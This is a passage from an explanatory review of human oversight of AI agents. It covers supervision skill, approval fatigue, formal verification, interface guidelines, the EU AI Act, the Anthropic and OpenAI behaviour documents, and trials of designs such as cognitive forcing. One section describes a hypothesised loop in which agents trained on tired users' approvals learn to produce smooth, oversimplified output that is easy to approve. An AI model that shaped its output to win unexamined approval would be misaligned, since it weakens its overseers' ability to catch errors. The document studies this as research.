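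This comparison is partly circular. An AI model rated users' expertise from the transcripts, based in part on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people who supervise well would tend to get higher ratings. Still, together the two studies suggest that users supervise an agent better if they understand the task, and that practice with agents doesn't replace that understanding.

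An agent can stop and ask questions, so users don't always have to spot problems alone. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and 35% of its stops are to offer a choice between approaches. This resembles the talkative first officer in Norman's thought experiment. But an agent can raise only the doubts it detects, so it may not stop if it misreads the task and the tests still pass.

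### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee?

If good supervision depends on understanding the task, an agent that does the task for people may gradually make them worse supervisors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest form of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which applies Bainbridge's ironies to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". This would be a serious problem if true, because laws and company guidelines often rely on human oversight to make agents safe.

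This position paper reviews other people's studies and contains no new data. It is most convincing on how hard it is to supervise an agent. Users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, judging accuracy and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces plans and actions faster than they can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

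The evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting harm is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study and the essay study that measured brain activity. Neither study looked at people who supervise agents, and both are weak evidence of lasting harm even in their own settings.

Approval fatigue is better supported, but it may not last. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, and someone who approves a dangerous command after 50 requests may refuse it the next morning. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants even got better at finding defects during a session, after they had seen their results. Mitchell and colleagues offer no study that tests whether supervising agents makes people worse at it over time. To show that it does, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and test whether they catch fewer planted errors than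 before.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired user approves whatever sounds fluent and confident. Training on her approvals could therefore favour agents that produce smooth summaries and oversimplified plans. These are easier to approve without thinking, so her oversight would get worse.

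This is an inference, and the paper calls the loop "potential". Each step is plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily. But nobody has demonstrated the whole loop in agents. Researchers could test it by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones, then comparing how often new reviewers catch each copy's mistakes.

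Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, rather than returning pages for her to judge, and because agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round suggests that people can adapt quickly if they find out what they missed, but outside a laboratory they may never find out.

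### Replacing human watching with tests and proofs

Another reply is that people shouldn't have to watch agents at all if machines can check the work. Ordinary tests check only a limited number of inputs, and every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the supplied tests. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. As *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains, this is attractive because the check can run on a laptop and could protect people from mistakes without making them audit every output.

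Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take almost six years. A machine checked the proofs, so people don't have to read them.

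The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the tested code, on a modelled computer, finishes for any input under 64 MB without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

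The case for having a person watch for failures of this kind is weak. A proof covers every input within its scope, and the program that checks it doesn't become less accurate after 50 requests. Keeping a person engaged to look for memory errors would waste her time.

But the user still has to check that the proof is about the right thing. Code that ignores refunds can run without crashing, so it could pass a proof like these and still send out wrong bills. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should behave but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. AI can look for logic bugs too, but it has to work out the implicit rules and may get them wrong.

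A proof can show that a program does what it is meant to do if someone has already defined that precisely. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Claude proved that compression code in the Linux operating system follows its published standard. Anthropic reports that a team of agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the agents' theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. In both cases, people had agreed on the goal long before the agents started.

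A proof also depends on its model of the computer and the software around the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified compression program that found a memory bug in the software the program ran on, which the proof did not cover. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the model, the assumptions and the specification, which is the exact statement of what the program must do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the refund example supports it.

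A proof can catch that defect only if someone first specifies that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero. Writing that rule takes the same understanding of the task that successful participants used to design a revealing test. But she has to think of the rule only once, and a machine can then check every later version of the code against it, which is a much better use of her attention than approving hundreds of commands.

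She loses some of this benefit if the agent also writes the specification. She then has to judge whether its rules are right and complete, and she may approve them as casually as she approved the commands. A short list of rules is easier to read than the code, but she can still fail to notice that one is missing.

Much office work has no complete specification. For the flood-barrier memo, software could check that the agent opened all 40 documents, copied every figure correctly and added up the costs. It could also check that the recommended plan keeps public access to the riverbank, but only if someone thought to make that a requirement.

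## What design guidelines and model rules ask for

Tests and proofs can take over some of the watching, but someone still has to choose which parts of a task the machine does and which it leaves to the user. Researchers, technology companies and the European Union have written guidance on this choice. Most of it protects the user's control, meaning her power to start, correct, overrule or stop the machine, and much less of it protects her engagement. If the flood-barrier analyst can reject a tool's memo with one click, she has control over it even if she approves every memo unread.

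### When a system should act, ask or stay silent

In the 1990s, some researchers built software agents that watched what a person was doing and took over parts of it. Others thought designers should focus on better tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz (1999) combined the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative design, the person and the system can each start, take over or hand back parts of a task.

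Horvitz's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. It could then fill in an appointment for her to check and save, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. She could also start it herself by clicking an icon.

To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants it to or doesn't. Only two differences between these values matter. Let *B* be how much the user gains if the system acts when she wants it to, and *C* how much she loses if it acts when she doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that she wants the service, the expected gain from acting is

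*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), so that is the threshold for acting. If *B* and *C* are equal, the system should act when *p* is above 50%. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when *p* is above 90%.

Asking has its own gain and cost. It usually helps less than acting when the user wants the service, because she has to answer first, but it also does less harm when she doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that opening the calendar saves her 30 seconds if she wants it and costs her 20 seconds if she doesn't. Asking first saves her 20 seconds or costs her 5. The average savings are:

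| Chance that she wants the calendar | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 seconds | −2.5 seconds | −15 seconds | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 5 seconds | Ask |
| 80% | 0 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | Act |

If asking weren't an option, acting would beat doing nothing when the chance that she wants the calendar is above 20/(30 + 20) = 40%. When asking is an option, it beats doing nothing above 5/(20 + 5) = 20%. Acting saves 10 seconds more than asking if she wants the calendar and wastes 15 seconds more if she doesn't, so acting beats asking above 15/(10 + 15) = 60%.

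The thresholds change with the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and dealing with an unwanted calendar would take up a full minute, LookOut should act without asking only when the probability that the user wants the calendar is at least about 85%. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the calendar covers less of the user's work. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long message than with a short one, and users could set the thresholds themselves.

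Horvitz mostly discusses losses from distraction and delay, but the formula can also include lost engagement. Suppose the user loses *E* because the system did something she would have benefited from doing herself. The gain from a wanted action falls to *B* − *E*, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*B* − *E* + *C*). In the calendar example where the system acts without asking, a loss of 10 seconds would raise the threshold from 40% to 50%. If *E* is greater than *B*, the action would be over-automation, and the system shouldn't take it even if the probability that she wants it is 100%.

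For scheduling, *E* is close to zero, since hardly anyone needs practice at opening a calendar. For a recommendation about where to build a flood barrier, *E* could be larger than *B*. But a user who sets the thresholds herself will probably leave *E* out, because she notices an interruption immediately but may not notice what she has failed to learn.

Another of Horvitz's principles is that a system should do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user pick the day. This leaves the user part of the task, but only because the system is uncertain about what she wants. As models get better at working out what users want, designers who follow this principle will leave them less to do.

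### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Twenty years later, a Microsoft team that included Horvitz turned advice of this kind into a checklist. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from company guidance, articles and research papers and grouped them into 35 concepts. They dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific, or not particular to AI. That left 20, and eleven team members looked for examples of them in 13 products. The team then merged, split and cut guidelines until it had 18.

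Next, 49 people with experience in interface design each examined one feature of a popular product, such as a music app's recommendations or a voice assistant's reminders. Across 20 products, they found 313 examples that followed a guideline and 277 that violated one. The team then reworded nine guidelines that people had confused, and 11 other experts generally preferred the new wording for eight of them.

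These tests show that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products. The team didn't measure how users performed, so the tests don't show whether following the guidelines makes users more accurate or better informed. The products also did much less than today's AI; a music app that picks the next song, for example, gives its user little reason to stay engaged.

Several of the guidelines could still make passive use less likely:

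| Guideline | How it could help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear what the system can do and how well (guidelines 1 and 2) | The user knows which output needs checking | She still has to check it |
| Make unwanted help easy to dismiss (8) | Refusing a suggestion takes little effort | She can dismiss a useful warning just as easily |
| Make errors easy to correct (9) | Checking is more worthwhile if errors are quick to fix | She has to notice the error first |
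| Do less when in doubt about the user's goals (10) | She may get several options instead of one | A system with no doubts can do everything |
| Make clear why the system did what it did (11) | She has reasons she can question | She may read the reasons and skip the evidence |

Guidelines 2 and 11 were among those that products violated most often. One participant complained that a navigation app always called its route the "best route" without giving the criteria. So designers were leaving out some of the information users need to judge a system's output.

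None of the 18 guidelines calls for designers to keep users thinking. An early version came closer, with a separate guideline about telling users when to take control, but the team found few examples of it in products and merged it into guideline 10. The team also left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs and benefits, because developers apply it inside the AI model, where someone inspecting the interface can't see it. Engagement is also hard to inspect, since an evaluator can see whether a screen has an "undo" button but not whether the person using it has thought about the content.

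Some guidelines could reduce engagement by saving effort. Guideline 7 is to make the AI easy to call on, and guideline 13 is to let it learn from the user's behaviour. If the analyst can get a summary with one click, she has less reason to start with the surveys. If the tool learns that she never opens technical appendices, it may stop showing them, including the one that shows the river was measured in a dry year. The same two guidelines would help her if the tool learned to format her references and she spent the time saved on the surveys. The checklist doesn't distinguish between these cases because it covers how to offer automation well, but not which work to automate.

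### Automate or augment?

Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019, distinguishes automating a task from augmenting the person who does it. It recommends automation when people lack the knowledge or ability to do the task, or when the task is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous. It recommends augmentation when people enjoy the task, when personal responsibility for the outcome matters, when the stakes are high, or when people's preferences are hard to communicate. Even for automated tasks, it advises giving people ways to oversee the result, such as previewing, editing or undoing it.

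By these criteria, the analyst should get help with reading and comparing the 40 documents but make the recommendation herself. The stakes are high, the committee holds her responsible, and she may find out what she cares about only while comparing the plans. A tool can search all 40 documents for every mention of maintenance, because that work is repetitive.

The advice about lack of ability is more doubtful. It is reasonable for a traveller who needs a menu translated and has no plans to learn the language. But a student also lacks the ability to solve the problems in a course, and she is taking the course to learn how. People who can't do a task are often poor at checking it, like the software student who handed over the database code. A better criterion would also include whether the person needs to learn the skill and whether someone else can check the work.

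High stakes are not always a reason to keep a person involved either, since her corrections can make a very accurate machine's results worse.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argued in the 1990s for tools that people operate directly, says a design can have high levels of both automation and human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) blames the assumption that more automation must mean less control on the ten-level scale of automation, which runs from human control to computer control. He proposes separate scales for automation and control.

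Surgical robots are one of Shneiderman's examples of high automation combined with high human control. They give the surgeon finer control by allowing more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. Shneiderman thinks such designs are especially useful for complex, poorly understood tasks, but he makes exceptions. An airbag needs high automation and low control because it has to inflate before anyone could approve it. At the other extreme, people who play the piano or bake usually want to do it themselves, because much of the value comes from doing it.

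He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the automatic flight-control system in Boeing's 737 MAX believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a sensor detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

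Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control are compatible is convincing when the machine and the person handle different parts of a task, as when a robot steadies the instrument and the surgeon decides where to cut. It is less convincing when both could do the same part. If a tool chooses the northern site, the analyst may be able to overrule it, but she didn't make the choice herself. Putting automation and control on separate scales doesn't remove that trade-off. Shneiderman supports his framework with examples and doesn't report an experiment that varied the two independently.

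People can also have control in his sense without being engaged. He mentions lifts, which people feel they operate themselves. A passenger chooses the floor and can press the alarm, but does no mental work on how the lift gets there and doesn't need to. His piano and baking examples deal more directly with protecting engagement, but people pursue those activities for enjoyment or mastery. Much office work is in between, since the analyst may not enjoy comparing cost estimates but still needs to understand them.

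### Lessons from the cockpit

In 2023, Horvitz and Abigail Sellen, also of Microsoft, published *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, which goes further than the 18 guidelines by asking designers to keep people mentally or physically engaged in the work instead of leaving them to monitor it. The article repeats Bainbridge's warnings about vigilance, sudden takeovers and lost skills, and adds a lesson from aviation accidents that people trust automation too much.

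People can also trust human colleagues too much. In 1977, two airliners collided at Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history, and investigators cited junior crew members' reluctance to challenge a captain as a contributing factor. Sellen and Horvitz conclude that crews need to question the pilot or autopilot in control.

Some of their advice would change who does what:

- Limit how much the AI does before a person has to take part.
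- Consider having the AI monitor the person, as a spellchecker does, instead of the reverse.
- Leave people the parts of a task that involve self-expression, creativity, social judgement and final decisions.
- Design the AI as a coach, so that people keep the skills they gain when they work without it.

A spellchecker shows why the second item is attractive. The writer still produces every sentence, while the software does the tedious work of watching for errors and doesn't get tired. An AI that worked this way would let the analyst write the memo, then point out that she had overlooked document 31. This would take her longer than having the AI write the memo, so it suits work where her understanding is worth the extra hours.

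Other advice helps people question the AI's output. Designers could show new users examples of correct and incorrect answers, display the system's uncertainty, and check usage data for signs of automation bias. That check works only if the company knows which suggestions were wrong.

The article also recommends letting users control how and when they take part in the work. This may conflict with keeping them engaged, since a busy user can choose not to take part at all. Sellen and Horvitz don't explain whether control or engagement should take priority. Shneiderman would also object to their central image, because he thinks computers are not teammates or collaborators and that designers do better when they stop treating them that way. The dispute matters less than it seems to, since both sides want the person to make the important decisions and carry the responsibility.

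### The EU's rule on automation bias

Companies can ignore this advice, but the EU's AI Act will make some oversight compulsory. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

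The article also names automation bias. Makers must enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. This is unusually specific for a law, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A recruiter could see the same warning hundreds of times and still accept every ranking of candidates.

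The rest of the article mostly protects control. A recruiter may be able to reject the system's ranking, but she will rarely have a reason to if she has seen only the top five applications. A separate provision comes closer to requiring engagement. It covers systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Even then, each of them could look at the system's answer first and simply agree.

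Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A general-purpose tool that summarises documents for a town council would probably not count as high-risk. For most everyday uses of AI, the rules that developers write for their own models affect engagement most directly.

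### When the user just wants the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic also uses its document, the January 2026 constitution for Claude, in training its models. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. The situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is not in her interest.

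Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The constitution allows for some dependence, since people can healthily rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything they learn, if the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it became unreliable. These conditions roughly separate sensible delegation from uncritical acceptance of an answer.

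OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*. Its October 2025 version already committed OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy, in a passage about large-scale abuses such as mass surveillance and manipulation. But a person can also become passive just by using a helpful tool every day. The October 2026 version makes human agency one of five central values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

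The word "understand" matters here because a user can choose and act without understanding much. But another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent, is the foundation of the Spec, and a user may intend to get an answer and move on.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that in such conflicts the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, she might later regret sending an angry email, or recognise that a harder choice serves her deeper commitments better. The model can mention this and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people about a bad idea but letting them go ahead.

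Three requests show how similar the two documents are in practice, and where they may differ.

Suppose an accountant with no interest in programming asks for a script that renames 500 files. Under either document, the model should write the script. Giving her a lesson on loops instead would waste her time and disregard her request.

Suppose a student says she has an exam on Friday and asks for the solution to a practice problem. Under the constitution, her wish to improve gives Claude a reason to offer a hint or explain the method. The Model Spec's passage on deeper commitments supports the same response. If she insists on the bare answer, the Spec's warning against substituting the model's judgement for hers suggests that the model should give it. Claude would probably also give it after voicing a concern, because the constitution tells it to respect people's decisions about their own lives.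 However, the constitution's test of what she would endorse on reflection leaves Claude somewhat freer to keep steering her towards the method.

That test fits some of the evidence on learning. The people who kept using AI in a strategy game knew it would not help them win later, so they might well have endorsed a tool that gave them less help. But reflection helps only if people know what they are losing. Someone who believes she learns just as much from finished answers could sincerely endorse a habit that harms her.

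Finally, suppose the analyst uploads her 40 documents and asks for a memo recommending a site. She isn't trying to learn anything, and even on reflection she may be happy to rely on the model. Neither document gives the model much reason to refuse, and refusing would be annoying. But the committee assumes that she has studied the surveys, and a test based on what the user would endorse doesn't account for the committee. Under both documents, models should also consider harm to other people, so a careful model could point out that the main survey measured the river in a dry year and that the two cost estimates cover different things. That would give her something specific to think about, though she could still forward the memo without considering either problem.

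A model often can't tell which of these users it is dealing with. The student may paste in the problem without mentioning an exam, so her request looks like any other. Horvitz's rule suggests asking when the model is unsure and the question takes little effort to answer, for example whether she wants the method or only the result. But the accountant would soon tire of the same question about every script. Models that remember earlier conversations could ask less often, and the new Spec includes guidance on using such context.

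Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, which their models may not follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious and do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a student who wants to pass on Friday but also wants to go to bed.

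According to Constantin, most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating an agent's side effects, though he cites an AI model's assessment that this made no practical difference. A user who is tired of reports can therefore ask for fewer, which respects her choice but may leave her less able to notice when something goes wrong.

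Developers can use the same freedom to protect engagement. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* praises a feature that does this for teenagers. A school has good reason to choose such a feature because it wants its students to learn, but an employer that pays for finished memos has less reason to, even if its trainee analysts would benefit.

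## Designs that keep users active, and how they performed in trials

A school or employer that wants people to keep thinking while they use AI can choose among several designs. All of them give the user more to do, so they are worth having only if the extra work prevents enough errors or teaches her enough. Some trials measured one of these benefits, while others mainly recorded users' reactions:

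| Design | What the user has to do | What the main trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Think before seeing or accepting the AI's answer | Error detection |
| Objections and alternatives from the AI | Respond to challenges | Mostly users' reactions |
| Questions or evidence in place of a verdict | Reach the conclusion herself | Accuracy of judgements |
| AI writing that unlocks after a first attempt | State a position and a reason for it | Error detection and time |
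| A copilot that guides | Carry out the harder steps | Task completion, with learning only as users reported it |
| Periodic return of control | Do the task by hand for a while | Error detection |
| Study modes | Work through questions and hints | Exam scores |

### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes users think before they see or accept the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions with 199 participants. They identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested an answer. In one version, participants decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third,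 they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| Share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions.

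Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. With forcing, people seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. Both groups were less accurate overall than the AI alone.

Users disliked forcing less than its reputation suggests. They rated it as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the system and desire to use it did not differ significantly. Users who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were the ones who clearly liked it less.

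People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit most from forcing, which worried the researchers because this group was already better at the task. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the rest, the latter not a significant change. But the two groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is weak.

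Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if its most important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompts.

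People asked to examine the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those asked to consider changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people with no prompts. After the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between people, examining assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no prompts. The abstract recommends the assumption questions for reducing over-reliance, but these results do not show that they work better than no prompts.

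Users' opinions were also a poor guide to how well the exercises worked. People who did both exercises gave higher helpfulness ratings than people who did only one, but they did not spot errors significantly more often.

### What friction costs

A feature that slows everyone down may cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose every answer comes with a 30-second wait, which adds 50 minutes to 100 answers, and the wait corrects 19 of every 100 wrong answers, as forcing did in the meal experiment (27% minus 8%). The cost of preventing one error then depends on how often the AI is wrong:

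| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors prevented per 100 answers | Waiting time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.75 | 11 minutes |
| 5% | 0.95 | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.19 | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Forcing has a larger downside if it also makes people reject good advice. Spending four hours may be worthwhile to prevent a wrong diagnosis, but not to prevent a badly chosen lunch. Adding friction to every answer therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves.

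Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, half of its errors fall in a tenth of the cases, and a program can identify that tenth. Making users wait only in those cases adds about 53 minutes of waiting per error prevented, a fifth of the wait per error prevented if they had to wait every time.

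The researchers did not test this proposal. The best support for it comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, which reserved second readings for the riskiest mammograms and still found more cancers. The trial did not force anyone to think first, so it supports targeting the riskiest cases more than it supports making people think first.

Targeting also depends on the AI's confidence being low when its answer is likely to be wrong. If its confidence in a wrong answer is high, no prompt appears, and users may take that as a sign that the answer is safe to accept.

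The case for adding friction where stakes are high is less direct. Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues describe a survey in *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work* suggesting that people already check more thoroughly when they think a task matters. If so, the people who most need a prompt are those who haven't noticed that the stakes are high. The flood-barrier analyst knows the site matters, but she may not realise that the choice depends on one survey from a dry year.

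### Objections, questions and evidence

Sarkar and colleagues want AI to point out such problems. They describe prototypes that help with a report while showing where sources conflict, offering other interpretations and asking probing questions. Such a tool could flag that one of the analyst's two cost estimates leaves out maintenance. The warning would take her only a moment to read and would restore some of the doubt that a polished summary removes. The article reports no trial.

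von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, cite earlier work in which challenges of this kind, known as provocations, made people scrutinise AI output more closely, for example when drawing up shortlists. They argue that provocations work better if they draw on knowledge of the subject. One of their tools, ArtBot, asks people looking at a painting whether their interpretation would change if they knew that the artist made it during a revolution. Another, Privy, helps AI developers find privacy risks and phrases its advice as questions. Both make users write down their own thoughts before giving more help.

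The evidence comes from observations of and comments by 13 people who used ArtBot and 12 who used the AI version of Privy. Many paused to work out what they thought, and some said the tools' questions raised points they had missed. Others wanted an authoritative interpretation of the painting or a finished privacy review. Some experts found the questions condescending, while some novices treated the tools as authorities. The researchers suspect that general questions such as "Why?" would have worked less well, but they did not test this.

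In 2023, Danry and colleagues tested questions more directly by asking 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically valid. An AI that turned its explanation into a question helped people spot flawed reasoning better than one that explained the flaw. But the AI was always correct, so the experiment could not show whether questions protect people from a mistaken system. A leading question based on a false premise might also mislead them.

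*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment that included wrong judgements. People checked factual claims with an AI assistant, which showed different people different parts of its work. Some forms of help raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right but lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing only the evidence avoided this:

| Accuracy of the people checking | Baseline | Evidence without the AI's verdict |
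|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% (not a significant difference) |

Hiding the AI's verdict produced one of the more promising results for keeping users active. The trial measured whether people reached the right answer, and the design adds no waiting time. The figures cover only claims on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, so they also support involving people when the AI is unsure. They do not show that hiding the verdict would help when the AI is nearly always right, and people might do better in that case by accepting it.

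A tool of this kind would give the analyst every passage about maintenance costs and let her decide what they imply for the northern site. She would still depend on the tool to find the right passages.

Being able to inspect the evidence can feel more useful than it is. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains court judgments and links its explanations to the original passages. Sixteen people without legal training worked faster, reported less effort and felt they understood the decision better with the tool than with a PDF. Their scores on comprehension questions did not reliably differ, but a study this small could have missed a real improvement.

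### Unlocking the AI after a first attempt

In most of these designs, the user judges something the AI has already produced. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, instead asked users for the extra effort before the AI wrote anything. They had 398 people write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. In the Engage-to-Unlock design, the assistant first acted as a tutor. Once a draft contained a position and a supporting argument, the writer could switch to an assistant that wrote text on request.

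Participants in another group could switch after the same delay as someone in the first group, regardless of what they had written themselves. The remaining participants had an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error.

| Group | Average writing time | Average checking time | Share of essay copied word for word from the AI |
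|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 minutes | 21.0 minutes | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 47% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 27% |
| Unlocked after a delay | 27.6 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 25% |

People with Engage-to-Unlock spent almost five minutes longer writing than people with an ordinary chatbot, but almost five minutes less checking. They were no less accurate, but did not find significantly more errors. When they found an error, they were better at identifying whether it was a misreport of the evidence or an unjustified conclusion (90% against 78%).

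Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the topic early gave people knowledge that made the later checks quicker. This is doubtful, because the group without AI did all their own thinking and writing, yet took 21 minutes to check the passages. Perhaps people who had spent longer on the essay hurried through the rest of the session because their pay was fixed.

Engage-to-Unlock reduced copying, which suggests that people wrote more of the text themselves. But they did not report a significantly stronger sense of control over the process or ownership of the essay. They rated the task as more effortful than people with an ordinary chatbot did, but not significantly more frustrating.

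The experiment cannot separate the lock's effect from the tutor's, because the ordinary chatbot had neither. The comparison with the delayed group is also weak. Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of randomly assigning people to it, and a software fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing assistant on schedule.

### A copilot that guides and a machine that hands back control

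Partial automation keeps users active by leaving them some of the steps. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two copilots (AI assistants built into other software). One tried to do the whole task. The other automated only repetitive steps, let the user correct its settings before it acted, and gave illustrated instructions for the rest.

Twenty people used both copilots in Google Sheets, a spreadsheet program, and in Figma, a screen-design program that none of them had used before. One task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region. Another was to design a web page with a login section and a display of products.

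| Result | Full automation | Guided copilot |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished the Sheets tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Average share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| People who finished the Figma tasks | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |

People also made fewer than half as many trial-and-error attempts with the guided copilot as with the automatic one (89 against 192). They spent much of their effort with the automatic copilot undoing its mistakes.

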